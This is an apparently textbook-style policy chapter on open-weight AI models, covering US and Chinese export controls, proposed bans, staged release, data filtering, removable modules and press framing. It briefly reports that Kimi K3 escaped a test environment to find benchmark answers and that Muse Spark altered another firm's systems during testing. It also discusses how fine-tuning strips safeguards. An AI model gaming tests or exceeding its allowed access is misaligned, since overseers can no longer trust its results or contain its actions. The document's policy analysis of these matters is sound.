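The chapter assumed that the United States led in open models, and described many American open models as more advanced than most closed models developed elsewhere. Two years later the best open models were Chinese, and American officials worried about American companies' dependence on them.

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 also favoured publication. It would have required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to many countries, but it excluded published weights. This exclusion followed US export law, which generally does not cover technology that anyone can obtain freely. A forum post, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that it left most open development outside the control. The Trump administration began rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would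 have had to comply.

In July 2025 the US administration went from tolerating open models to promoting them. Its AI Action Plan let developers choose between open and closed release and proposed to help startups and academics get computing power. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that Washington had come to see advanced open models as having geostrategic value. The plan didn't set a level of danger at which the government would stop a release, so it was less clear than under NTIA's approach what would override the presumption of openness.

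### The framework for reviewing closed models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review advanced models before release. Officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

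According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During a 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it securely and log everyone who used it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that a classified benchmark will help decide which models qualify, and questions whether officials could use the review to extract concessions from developers.

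The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release, so on paper the presumption in their favour is nearly complete. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they might later extend the framework to open models. Fortune (2026) found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what would happen if they did.

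MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that excluding these models makes no sense, citing Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access because of a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy asks why a decision to publish should exempt the newer model from the tests that the older one needed.

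Review before release is more valuable for an open model, because the developer cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. There is still a case for sparing small developers, since a month's delay may set them back too far while they try to catch up. But an exemption based on a company's size or a model's ability would spare them without also exempting Meta.

The exclusion also applies to the models that worry Washington most. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the best open models and the best Chinese ones had a "huge overlap". Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replied in effect that the framework could never have dealt with them, because it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and Moonshot has less reason to want it than OpenAI does.

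In June, the Commerce Department required a licence to export Anthropic's closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. The directive led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not simply block foreigners because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The directive treated using a model on a company's servers as an export, even though the weights never left Anthropic.

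The government could not have forced the withdrawal of published weights this way. People who distrust such orders see this as an advantage of open models, while those who think the government needs a way to stop a model in an emergency see it as a reason to review models before publication. The framework does not include such a review.

### China's draft export controls

Xi Jinping, China's president, called for open source, openness and sharing in AI in a speech on 17 July 2026. Webster points out that the same speech also asked for greater awareness of risk and for AI that remains secure and controllable, and that Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014. Xi did not explain whether openness or security would take priority if they conflicted over a particular model.

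Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the Chinese government to stop open releases. Censors and identity checks already control how people in China reach a large audience, and running the best models takes expensive hardware. Webster thinks the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a policy change. China also screens models before companies offer them to the Chinese public. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, a developer must show the Cyberspace Administration that its model meets strict content rules.

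On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft revision of its list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, lists 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exporting core technology from large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and from AI agents that serve defence, essential infrastructure or core government work. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher quoted in the article, says exports of "core" large models would be prohibited and exports of "important" ones restricted.

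AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but exclude access through an API, a website or an app. Foreign customers could therefore keep using a Chinese company's service even if the company could not give them the weights. The US directive to Anthropic, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use of a hosted service.

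The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open source, which protects models such as Kimi K3 that anyone can already download. Publishing the weights of a new model may still count as an export. A developer could argue that the model enters the public domain at the moment of publication and so escapes the controls, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the draft's simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which nobody would need if publication removed the need for a licence.

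The more natural reading is that past releases need no licence, while a new open release needs one if the model contains restricted technology and is banned if it contains prohibited technology. But China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Posting a file for anyone to download, with no foreign buyer or partner, does not clearly fit any of these. The final text could settle the question either way.

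If the natural reading is right, China would still allow release by default, since the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Officials could override that default by adding a model's technology to the catalogue, without having to show that a particular release would cause harm. They would also act before publication, when a restriction can still work.

The consultation ended on 15 November, but the ministry required exporters to register certain transfers from the day it published the draft. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the proposal did not immediately stop open releases. AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had discussed whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models. Such a limit could affect services as well as weights.

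### What Washington has done about Chinese models

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions were possible. Moonshot denied the accusation. Nathan Lambert thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably come out too late to be much use in training Moonshot's Kimi K3. The technology companies' open letter followed on 24 July.

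By early December the government had restricted its own use of one Chinese developer's models and tightened access to chips, but had not banned Chinese open-weight models in general.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Use and purchase by federal civilian agencies | Issued in late July, made public on 19 October |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Use of any foreign adversary's models in federal systems | Not passed by 19 October |
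| Entity List | Exports of American goods and technology to a listed company | Includes Z.ai; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Liability for hosting companies | American companies that host Chinese models | Considered in 2025 |
| Rules on remote access to chips | Use of advanced American chips from abroad | Issued in November 2026 |

The DeepSeek order also requires agencies to remove other companies' products that were developed with DeepSeek's models, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). One stated concern is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities could access American data. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but it does not apply to a copy of the model's weights on an American server. A local copy raises different questions, such as whether its training left hidden weaknesses.

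The order does not bind private companies, but The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that it may influence software firms and cloud providers. A company that sells to both banks and federal agencies might drop DeepSeek for all its customers rather than maintain two versions of its product. The Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) supports extending the ban on agency use to every model from a foreign adversary, as the No Adversarial AI Act would do.

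Z.ai is on the US Entity List, which requires American companies to get a licence before exporting to a named business but does not forbid them to use what that business publishes. Hugging Face could therefore use a model from a listed company to investigate its breach. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models in place of a general ban.

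The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls for further measures in a November joint report with the Select Committee. The report compares Chinese models to cheap telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers installed despite warnings and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace. It argues that models are harder to remove because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling customers where it came from. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations use, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit distillation.

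The committee also cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The breaches are more direct evidence of harm than a laboratory test, but they strengthen the case for a ban only if a ban could have kept the model from the attacker. An American rule on companies' use of DeepSeek probably would not have.

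### Could a ban work?

Critics of a ban argue that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US law would stop honest companies while criminals downloaded the files elsewhere. MacCarthy replies that most people get large models from Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US law can reach all four companies. The models would survive on obscure sites, as other illegal goods do, but fewer people would find or trust them. MacCarthy compares such a law to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns.

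How well a rule on cloud companies works depends on the size of the model. It would hinder criminals who had to rent hardware to run Kimi K3, but not those running smaller models on their own equipment. Once someone has a smaller model, enforcing a ban depends on finding the copy, and the first LLaMA spread through a link on a message board without help from a hosting company. MacCarthy accepts that foreign clouds and users are the weak point, and sees cooperation with China as the remedy.

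A ban would also have to deal with the many modified versions of models such as Qwen. A rule that covered only Alibaba's original files would be easy to evade by renaming a modified version. If the rule covered every model derived from those files, companies would have to trace the origins of models whose makers may have left no record of them. Any effective ban would therefore first require finding out which models are running, as the House committee proposes.

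Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about the legal route as well. Just Security calls it "puzzling" to use export controls to restrict what American companies import. It recommends that developers who allege intellectual property theft go to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing imports. The government has also considered using emergency economic powers, but the statute that grants them protects the import of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that protection in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A court would have to decide whether model weights also count as informational materials.

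Controlling the export of American open models would be no simpler. Another article in Just Security points out that the controls would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. For example, rules on remote access to chips affect a developer while it is still training a model.

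Even an effective ban would have drawbacks. Uren opposes one because Chinese models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have helped defend against attacks. An article for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues for regulating "conduct, not code" and warns that a ban could weaken competition in the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favors focusing on the companies that provide access to models.

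MacCarthy proposes testing every capable model, open or closed, and outlawing those that fail, rather than banning open models in general. Just Security would require models from any country to pass such a test before entering the American market. Exceptions to openness would then depend on how dangerous a model is rather than where it comes from. The test would have to include versions of the model with the safeguards removed, since attackers would use those. MacCarthy does not fully address this problem, answering only that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models.

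A US test could keep a dangerous Chinese model off American services, but it could not stop the developer from publishing the model. China's government could stop publication, and its draft catalogue would give it a procedure for doing so. MacCarthy hopes the prospect of access to the American market would persuade China to cooperate. A company that gives its weights away may care less about that market than one that sells there, though Moonshot wants a share of large hosting companies' revenue and could lose that income if its models were excluded.

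## What lies between open weights and closed models?

If tests show that letting anyone download a model would be dangerous, the developer could still let people use it on the company's own machines, publish the weights later, or publish a version without the dangerous ability. Governments could also pursue some of the aims of open release by other means, such as paying for public models. Each option keeps only some of the benefits of openness.

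### Using a model without holding its weights

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep powerful models on their own machines and let outsiders use them remotely. The developer must limit what people do with the model and prevent them from copying or altering it, since either would let them escape the limits. An ordinary API is a basic version of this. A more elaborate version gives different users different permissions, so that a vaccine laboratory might get answers that are withheld from the public.

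Research on a model's internal calculations needs more than an API, but outsiders can do some of it remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research project with US government funding, runs large open-weight models on shared machines. A researcher sends it a program that reads or changes a model's activations, and gets back the results. This shows that remote experiments are technically possible, but not that a company would allow them on a closed model. Companies have a commercial reason to refuse, since detailed internal data could help a rival distil the model. Remote fine-tuning is riskier still because, as Tse and colleagues point out, it can override a hosted model's safeguards even though the weights never leave the company.

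Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, isolated environments in which researchers experiment with a model without access to the raw weights. They think developers who believe in openness should be prepared to pay for the machines and the monitoring.

The vetted-user programmes of 2026 give trusted people stronger tools on the provider's own service. Examples are Anthropic's programme for defenders and Z.ai's programme for the most sensitive hacking functions of GLM-5.3. The provider can still cut off anyone who abuses this access, but users remain dependent on the provider and have to share their data with it.

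A developer can also let approved researchers download the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose this for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Their precedents are dbGaP, a US archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which holds medical information about volunteers. Scientists must apply to use either one and must meet security standards. Unlike remote access, a download gives these researchers the same research benefits as open weights.

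When only approved users may download a model, a single leak can make it available to everybody, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA in 2023. If each of 1,000 approved researchers independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. With 20 researchers it would be 2%. Approved downloads therefore suit small groups with good security, or models whose leak would do only minor harm.

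### Publishing in steps

OpenAI took nine months to publish GPT-2 in full. Recent staged releases have been much faster. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to selected partners, then on its own service, then as public weights, over about two weeks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

During such an interval the developer can watch how people use the model and correct faults before they become permanent, but twelve days may not be long enough to find them. Moonshot waited about as long before publishing the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 in July. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August, when anyone could already download it, for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

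A delay is more useful if the developer has a particular question to answer. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests, in which it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available and released it. Özcan and colleagues call this approach sensible but note that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

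*Beyond the Binary* (2025, posted as a paper by the Centre for Future Generations in February 2026) proposes replacing such individual decisions with shared tiers. Özcan and colleagues want how open a release is to depend on how well the developer has shown that the model is safe. Most models could stay fully open. Stronger ones would face stricter tests, and the weights of some might go only to verified researchers. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers might have to present a safety case, which sets out precise claims about a model, the evidence for each, and the argument connecting them.

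The proposal does not specify the thresholds, and most of the disagreement about open release would reappear when somebody tried to set them. Because publication is permanent, an uncertain institute would also have reason to start every strong model in a restrictive tier.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge the hardest problem, which is that models may become so capable that no open tier is safe for them, leaving most of the world without access. They accept that outcome and say that a model nobody can release safely should stay unreleased. They suggest that, in the meantime, developers who care about openness could help people use existing open models instead of always publishing stronger ones. That would help a school or a small business, but it would not reduce the power of the companies that control frontier models.

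### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can teach a finished model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but the knowledge stays in the weights and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could avoid the problem by removing the relevant documents before training.

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen", and let through about 92% of the main training data without further review. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, then checked the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document.

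The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, and gave them multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Models can guess on such tests, and always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard version, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder test in which the model rated each answer separately. On that test the filtered models did about as well as chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

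The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Fine-tuning had defeated earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the safeguards used for comparison, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

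This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive publication, though it has limits. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. A government or a large criminal group could use far more computing power and text. The models were also small, weaker than others of their size, and lacked knowledge of only one subject.

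Filtered models can still use dangerous information they are given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the summary came with the question. An AI agent with a search tool could find such papers itself. Circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, made supplied information harder to use, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They add that people who can search for the papers may gain little from the model.

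Filtering also appears to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no special knowledge to produce abuse, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

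Moonshot tried partial filtering on a model about 400 times larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, and its hacking ability rose during that training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises the model practised on. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

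It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

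The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. If so, filtering works better for biology, where a model needs particular facts, than for hacking.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and says the model trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its figures, the cuts also moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, which suggests that the release adds little risk. But the same rule would permit a far more dangerous model next year if closed models had also advanced.

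All of these numbers come from Moonshot's own test, and the comparison Maier describes covers only the model as released. An attacker might restore the missing skill by having the model practise on security tasks, as Z.ai did to create GLM-5.3, though few groups could retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion weights. Even so, Moonshot published scores with and without a safeguard, which is unusual, and other developers could do the same.

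### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it. A developer that wanted one model for the public and another for virologists would have to train both, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a way to get both from one training run. The researchers were mostly from the company AE Studio and worked with Anthropic.

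GRAM adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for every sensitive subject. A layer's output is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + … + m₄ × module₄(h)

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model. During training, general text updates the core. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only part of the time, about half in the main experiment. Updating the core more often makes the model better at virology but leaves more of the knowledge behind when the developer deletes the module.

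The researchers scored each model on a subject by how much of an ordinary model's training it took to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means all of the training, and 0.6 means 60%. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters with the module for that subject on, and 0.61 on stories about deadlines with that subject's module off. A separate model trained without the deadline stories scored 0.65. GRAM had a clearer advantage when half the training documents had no subject labels, a more realistic test because no real developer could label every document correctly. It scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, while a model trained with ordinary filtering scored 0.85 because unlabelled documents had slipped through.

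A small model can score 0.6 on a subject it has forgotten because much of its ability to predict specialist text is general knowledge of language. The gap between scores on kept and removed subjects grew as the models increased in size from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

For open release, Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the rest of the model. Vetted laboratories could then use the complete model on the developer's machines. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and it would make the deleted modules a target for thieves. Switching a module back on restores the ability, so a thief who published one comparatively small file would make that ability available to everyone who had downloaded the open part of the model.

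The attempts to retrain the missing knowledge were also limited, using about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and may never do so. It adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Moonshot seems to have had this problem with hacking.

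The options compare as follows.

| Option | What it keeps | What it gives up | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Wide use | Privacy, independence, study of the model's internals | OpenAI with GPT-3 |
| Remote research access | Many experiments on internals | Independence from the host | National Deep Inference Fabric, with open models |
| Vetted users | Strong tools for defenders | Equal access, privacy | Anthropic, Z.ai |
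| Approved downloads | Private, repeatable research | Access for everyone else, until a leak | Meta with the first LLaMA |
| Staged or delayed release | All the benefits, later | Time, and control after the last step | OpenAI, Z.ai, Moonshot |
| Filtered weights | Nearly all the benefits | Good uses of the missing knowledge | O'Brien and colleagues; Moonshot in part |
| Removable modules | The same, plus a full version for vetted users | The public's use of the missing knowledge | Roland and colleagues, in small models |

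Only the options that end with public weights give everyone privacy and independence from the provider, but they also leave the developer with no way to correct a mistake. A developer can make a mistake less likely by filtering its data and releasing the model in stages, but it still has to decide when the remaining risk is low enough.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for making that decision, in which Tse and colleagues assess a release along four dimensions.

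| Dimension | What an assessor considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model and under what controls | Anyone can run it anywhere, without the developer's controls |
| Threat source | Who or what might cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | Which abilities make the harm possible | Abilities that further training could bring out also count |
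| Societal resilience | How well society can resist harm and recover | Defenders can adapt the model for their own use |

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release is unacceptable when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. A model might therefore be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable once every company that makes custom DNA must check what its customers order.

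The first three dimensions explain why the framework calls for action at a lower level of ability when the weights are public. The developer loses the controls of a hosted service and can no longer rely on most people lacking the skill to remove the model's built-in safeguards, because a professional team can remove them once and publish the altered version for ordinary users to run. Assessors therefore have to judge the worst version that a well-equipped attacker could make from the weights.

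The same risk can be counted twice. If testers have already fine-tuned a model to bring out its worst abilities, the possibility of fine-tuning is no longer a reason to lower the threshold as well, though the loss of monitoring and account controls still is. The fourth dimension can also work in favour of release, because open models help defenders. Tse and colleagues say this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain from the models.

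The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, developers may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, they must limit access, for example through staged release, hosted access or downloads for approved users. In the red zone, they suspend the release. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the only measures left are those others can take, such as checks by the platforms that host the model.

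The framework gives developers few numbers. It asks for an overall judgement across the four dimensions, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a developer assessing its own model has an interest in the result. Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 shows the difficulty. Tse and colleagues present the steps before publication as a good example of choosing a release channel, but the framework reserves full publication for models whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 a month later, got past its safeguards most of the time with simple methods, and found considerable hacking ability. Partners had tested the model carefully before its release, but that does not settle whether it belonged in the green zone.

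### Public models and other substitutes

Some aims of openness can be pursued whether or not companies openly release their best models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, identifies three main goals of open release: outside evaluation of models, faster progress, and wider control over AI. It suggests that developers could make outside evaluation possible by giving auditors and researchers access, and that governments could pursue the other two goals by funding research and giving the public more say. The paper concludes that some models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first, and that developers should look for alternatives with many of the same benefits.

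One easy measure is legal protection for outside testers. People who probe a hosted model for dangerous faults may break its terms of service, and the company can close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to punish research done in good faith. That would make closed models easier to criticise, though testers would still have only the access that the service provides.

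Governments can also pay for computing. O'Brien and colleagues used Isambard, a publicly funded British supercomputer, to run attacks on their filtered models, and developed their filters on processors donated by a cloud company. Published weights would have been of little use to them without such machines, so public computing complements open models as much as it replaces them.

A more ambitious option is for public institutions to train models themselves. In September 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which excludes websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them. Apertus is thus more transparent than most commercial open models, and its developers showed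 more respect for consent. It is also far less capable than frontier models, with a fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3. A government that paid for a frontier model would face the same choice as any company about whether to publish the weights.

Leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against threats such as distillation and theft of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes that any company using this protection should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

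The schedule matters most because American companies publish open models irregularly, so a business that builds on one cannot know whether a successor will come. The institute thinks this is a main reason developers choose Chinese models. Regular releases would address many open-weight users' concern about depending on the original developer. The evaluation would give someone outside the company a chance to stop a release.

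The two conditions could conflict, however. An evaluator would face pressure to approve a model that customers were expecting, and a company that disliked the obligation could offer a weak model, depending on how the law defined "capable". A company could also decline the safe harbour and publish nothing. The bargain would also harm competition in one way, because it would let the largest developers cooperate more closely in exchange for releases meant to reduce their market power.

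### Who decides who gets in?

Every gated scheme needs someone to decide who gets access. A company might favour paying customers and friendly researchers over its critics. Even an impartial committee would tend to trust applicants from well-known institutions. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers, and a scheme that required credentials might have excluded the people who went on to produce some of the most useful research on open models. Users can also lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did under the US export order of June 2026, however carefully the company had vetted them.

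The best reply is to let someone other than the developer decide who gets access. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health, rather than the scientists who collected the data, decide who may use the records in dbGaP. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers' accounts on AI services. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would make arbitrary refusals easier to challenge, though they would not stop a government from overruling the committee.

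The committee would still make mistakes, and how serious they are depends on whether it approves hosted access or downloads. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom intend harm, and the committee refuses nine of those ten and 5% of the honest applicants. It would admit one attacker and turn away about 500 honest people. On a hosted service, the provider could later close the attacker's account, and the committee could reverse its refusals. With downloads, the committee could still reverse its refusals, but it could not take back the attacker's copy.

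Another reply to the objection is to restrict access to less of the model. If developers could reliably separate a model's knowledge of dangerous virology from everything else, they could publish the rest and require approval only for the virology. A rejected applicant would go without one specialised ability instead of the whole model. This is the most attractive reply, but it depends on methods that researchers have tested only on small models.

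None of these replies helps people who cannot safely identify themselves. A dissident who applies for access has to say who they are and perhaps why they want it, and a government may be able to obtain that record. For such a person, applying to even a fair and generous committee is a poor substitute for downloading a model anonymously.

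## How is openness framed in public debate?

People who argue about open models must choose which facts to mention and how to describe them. Communication scholars call this framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable to promote a particular view of it. A frame typically includes a definition of a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though a given text may include only some of these.

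Here are two invented sentences about Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3:

- "Z.ai has given every small business a free tool for finding holes in its own software."
- "Z.ai has given every criminal gang a free tool for finding holes in other people's software."

Each sentence is partly true, since anyone who runs the model can use it to look for flaws. Entman's four functions of framing show where the sentences differ.

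| Function | "Every small business" | "Every criminal gang" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Good security costs too much | Attacks are becoming easier |
| Cause | Expensive closed tools | Z.ai's decision to publish |
| Judgement | Z.ai was generous | Z.ai was reckless |
| Remedy | More releases like this one | Limits on such releases |

Neither sentence states its remedy, but most readers could infer it. Both also leave out the cost of the hardware and the two weeks in which selected partners tested the model before Z.ai published it.

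Entman's main evidence that wording matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die under it.

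A frame can also keep a remedy out of the discussion. According to Entman, American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered a choice between immediate war and sanctions probably followed by war. It hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because political leaders had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. But Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Readers have their own beliefs, and someone who cares strongly about civil liberties may reject a policy however a pollster words the question.

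### What six newspapers printed

Paris and colleagues studied how the press covers openness in AI, using 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025 in six newspapers. These were the American *USA Today*, *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, the French *Le Monde*, and China's English-language *China Daily*. They searched for phrases such as "open source AI" and "open weights", and kept articles with at least one whole sentence about openness. One researcher read every article in its original language, noted its main topic and how much of it concerned openness, then labelled the relevant passages and grouped the labels into themes.

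These papers published almost nothing on the subject before June 2023, and 79 of the articles appeared in the ten weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Only 30 articles were entirely about openness. The most common main topic was a company or its latest model, in 94 articles, while 25 were mainly about security and safety.

| Type of claim | Articles with at least one | Passages presented as opinion or as disputed |
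|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | 147 (66%) | 56% |
| Risk to society | 71 (32%) | 64% |
| Benefit to the company | 59 (26%) | 38% |

Benefits to society appeared in about twice as many articles as risks. The most frequent benefits were innovation and the freedom to build on a model, which appeared in 81 articles. The most frequent risk was misuse, which appeared in 44. Reporters were most likely to state commercial motives as fact and least likely to do so with the claim that openness makes AI safer, which they presented as someone's opinion 87% of the time.

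*China Daily* supplied almost a quarter of the articles and was consistently positive about openness, which pulls these totals towards benefits. Some benefits also follow from the definition of openness, so an article can name one just by saying that anyone may build on a model. The totals don't measure emphasis, because an article counts equally whether it gives a danger one clause or a whole page.

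Of 156 English-language articles, 146 used "open source" to describe an AI system and four used "open weight". Paris and colleagues found 92 passages that defined openness in AI. Of these, 35 mentioned source code, six weights and four data, while 40 did not specify which part of the system was open. A reader who relied on such definitions would not learn that most "open" models consist of published weights without the means to reproduce them.

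Some articles were wrong about how open a system was. *USA Today* called the DeepSeek app "completely open-source" when the app was proprietary and only the model behind it was open. *The New York Times* described the first LLaMA as software that people could freely copy, modify and reuse, although Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers. *Le Monde* called GPT-2 open in one article and closed in another.

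Paris and colleagues also criticise the coverage for presenting openness as an either-or choice. Few articles mentioned degrees of openness, except when discussing openwashing, and few adjusted their arguments to the kind of AI concerned. Paris and colleagues point out that publishing a deepfake generator would probably do more harm than publishing a model that classifies films. Journalists were only partly responsible, because the executives, researchers and officials they quoted often spoke in the same terms. Meta was overrepresented among the sources quoted in American papers, and Mistral among those in *Le Monde*.

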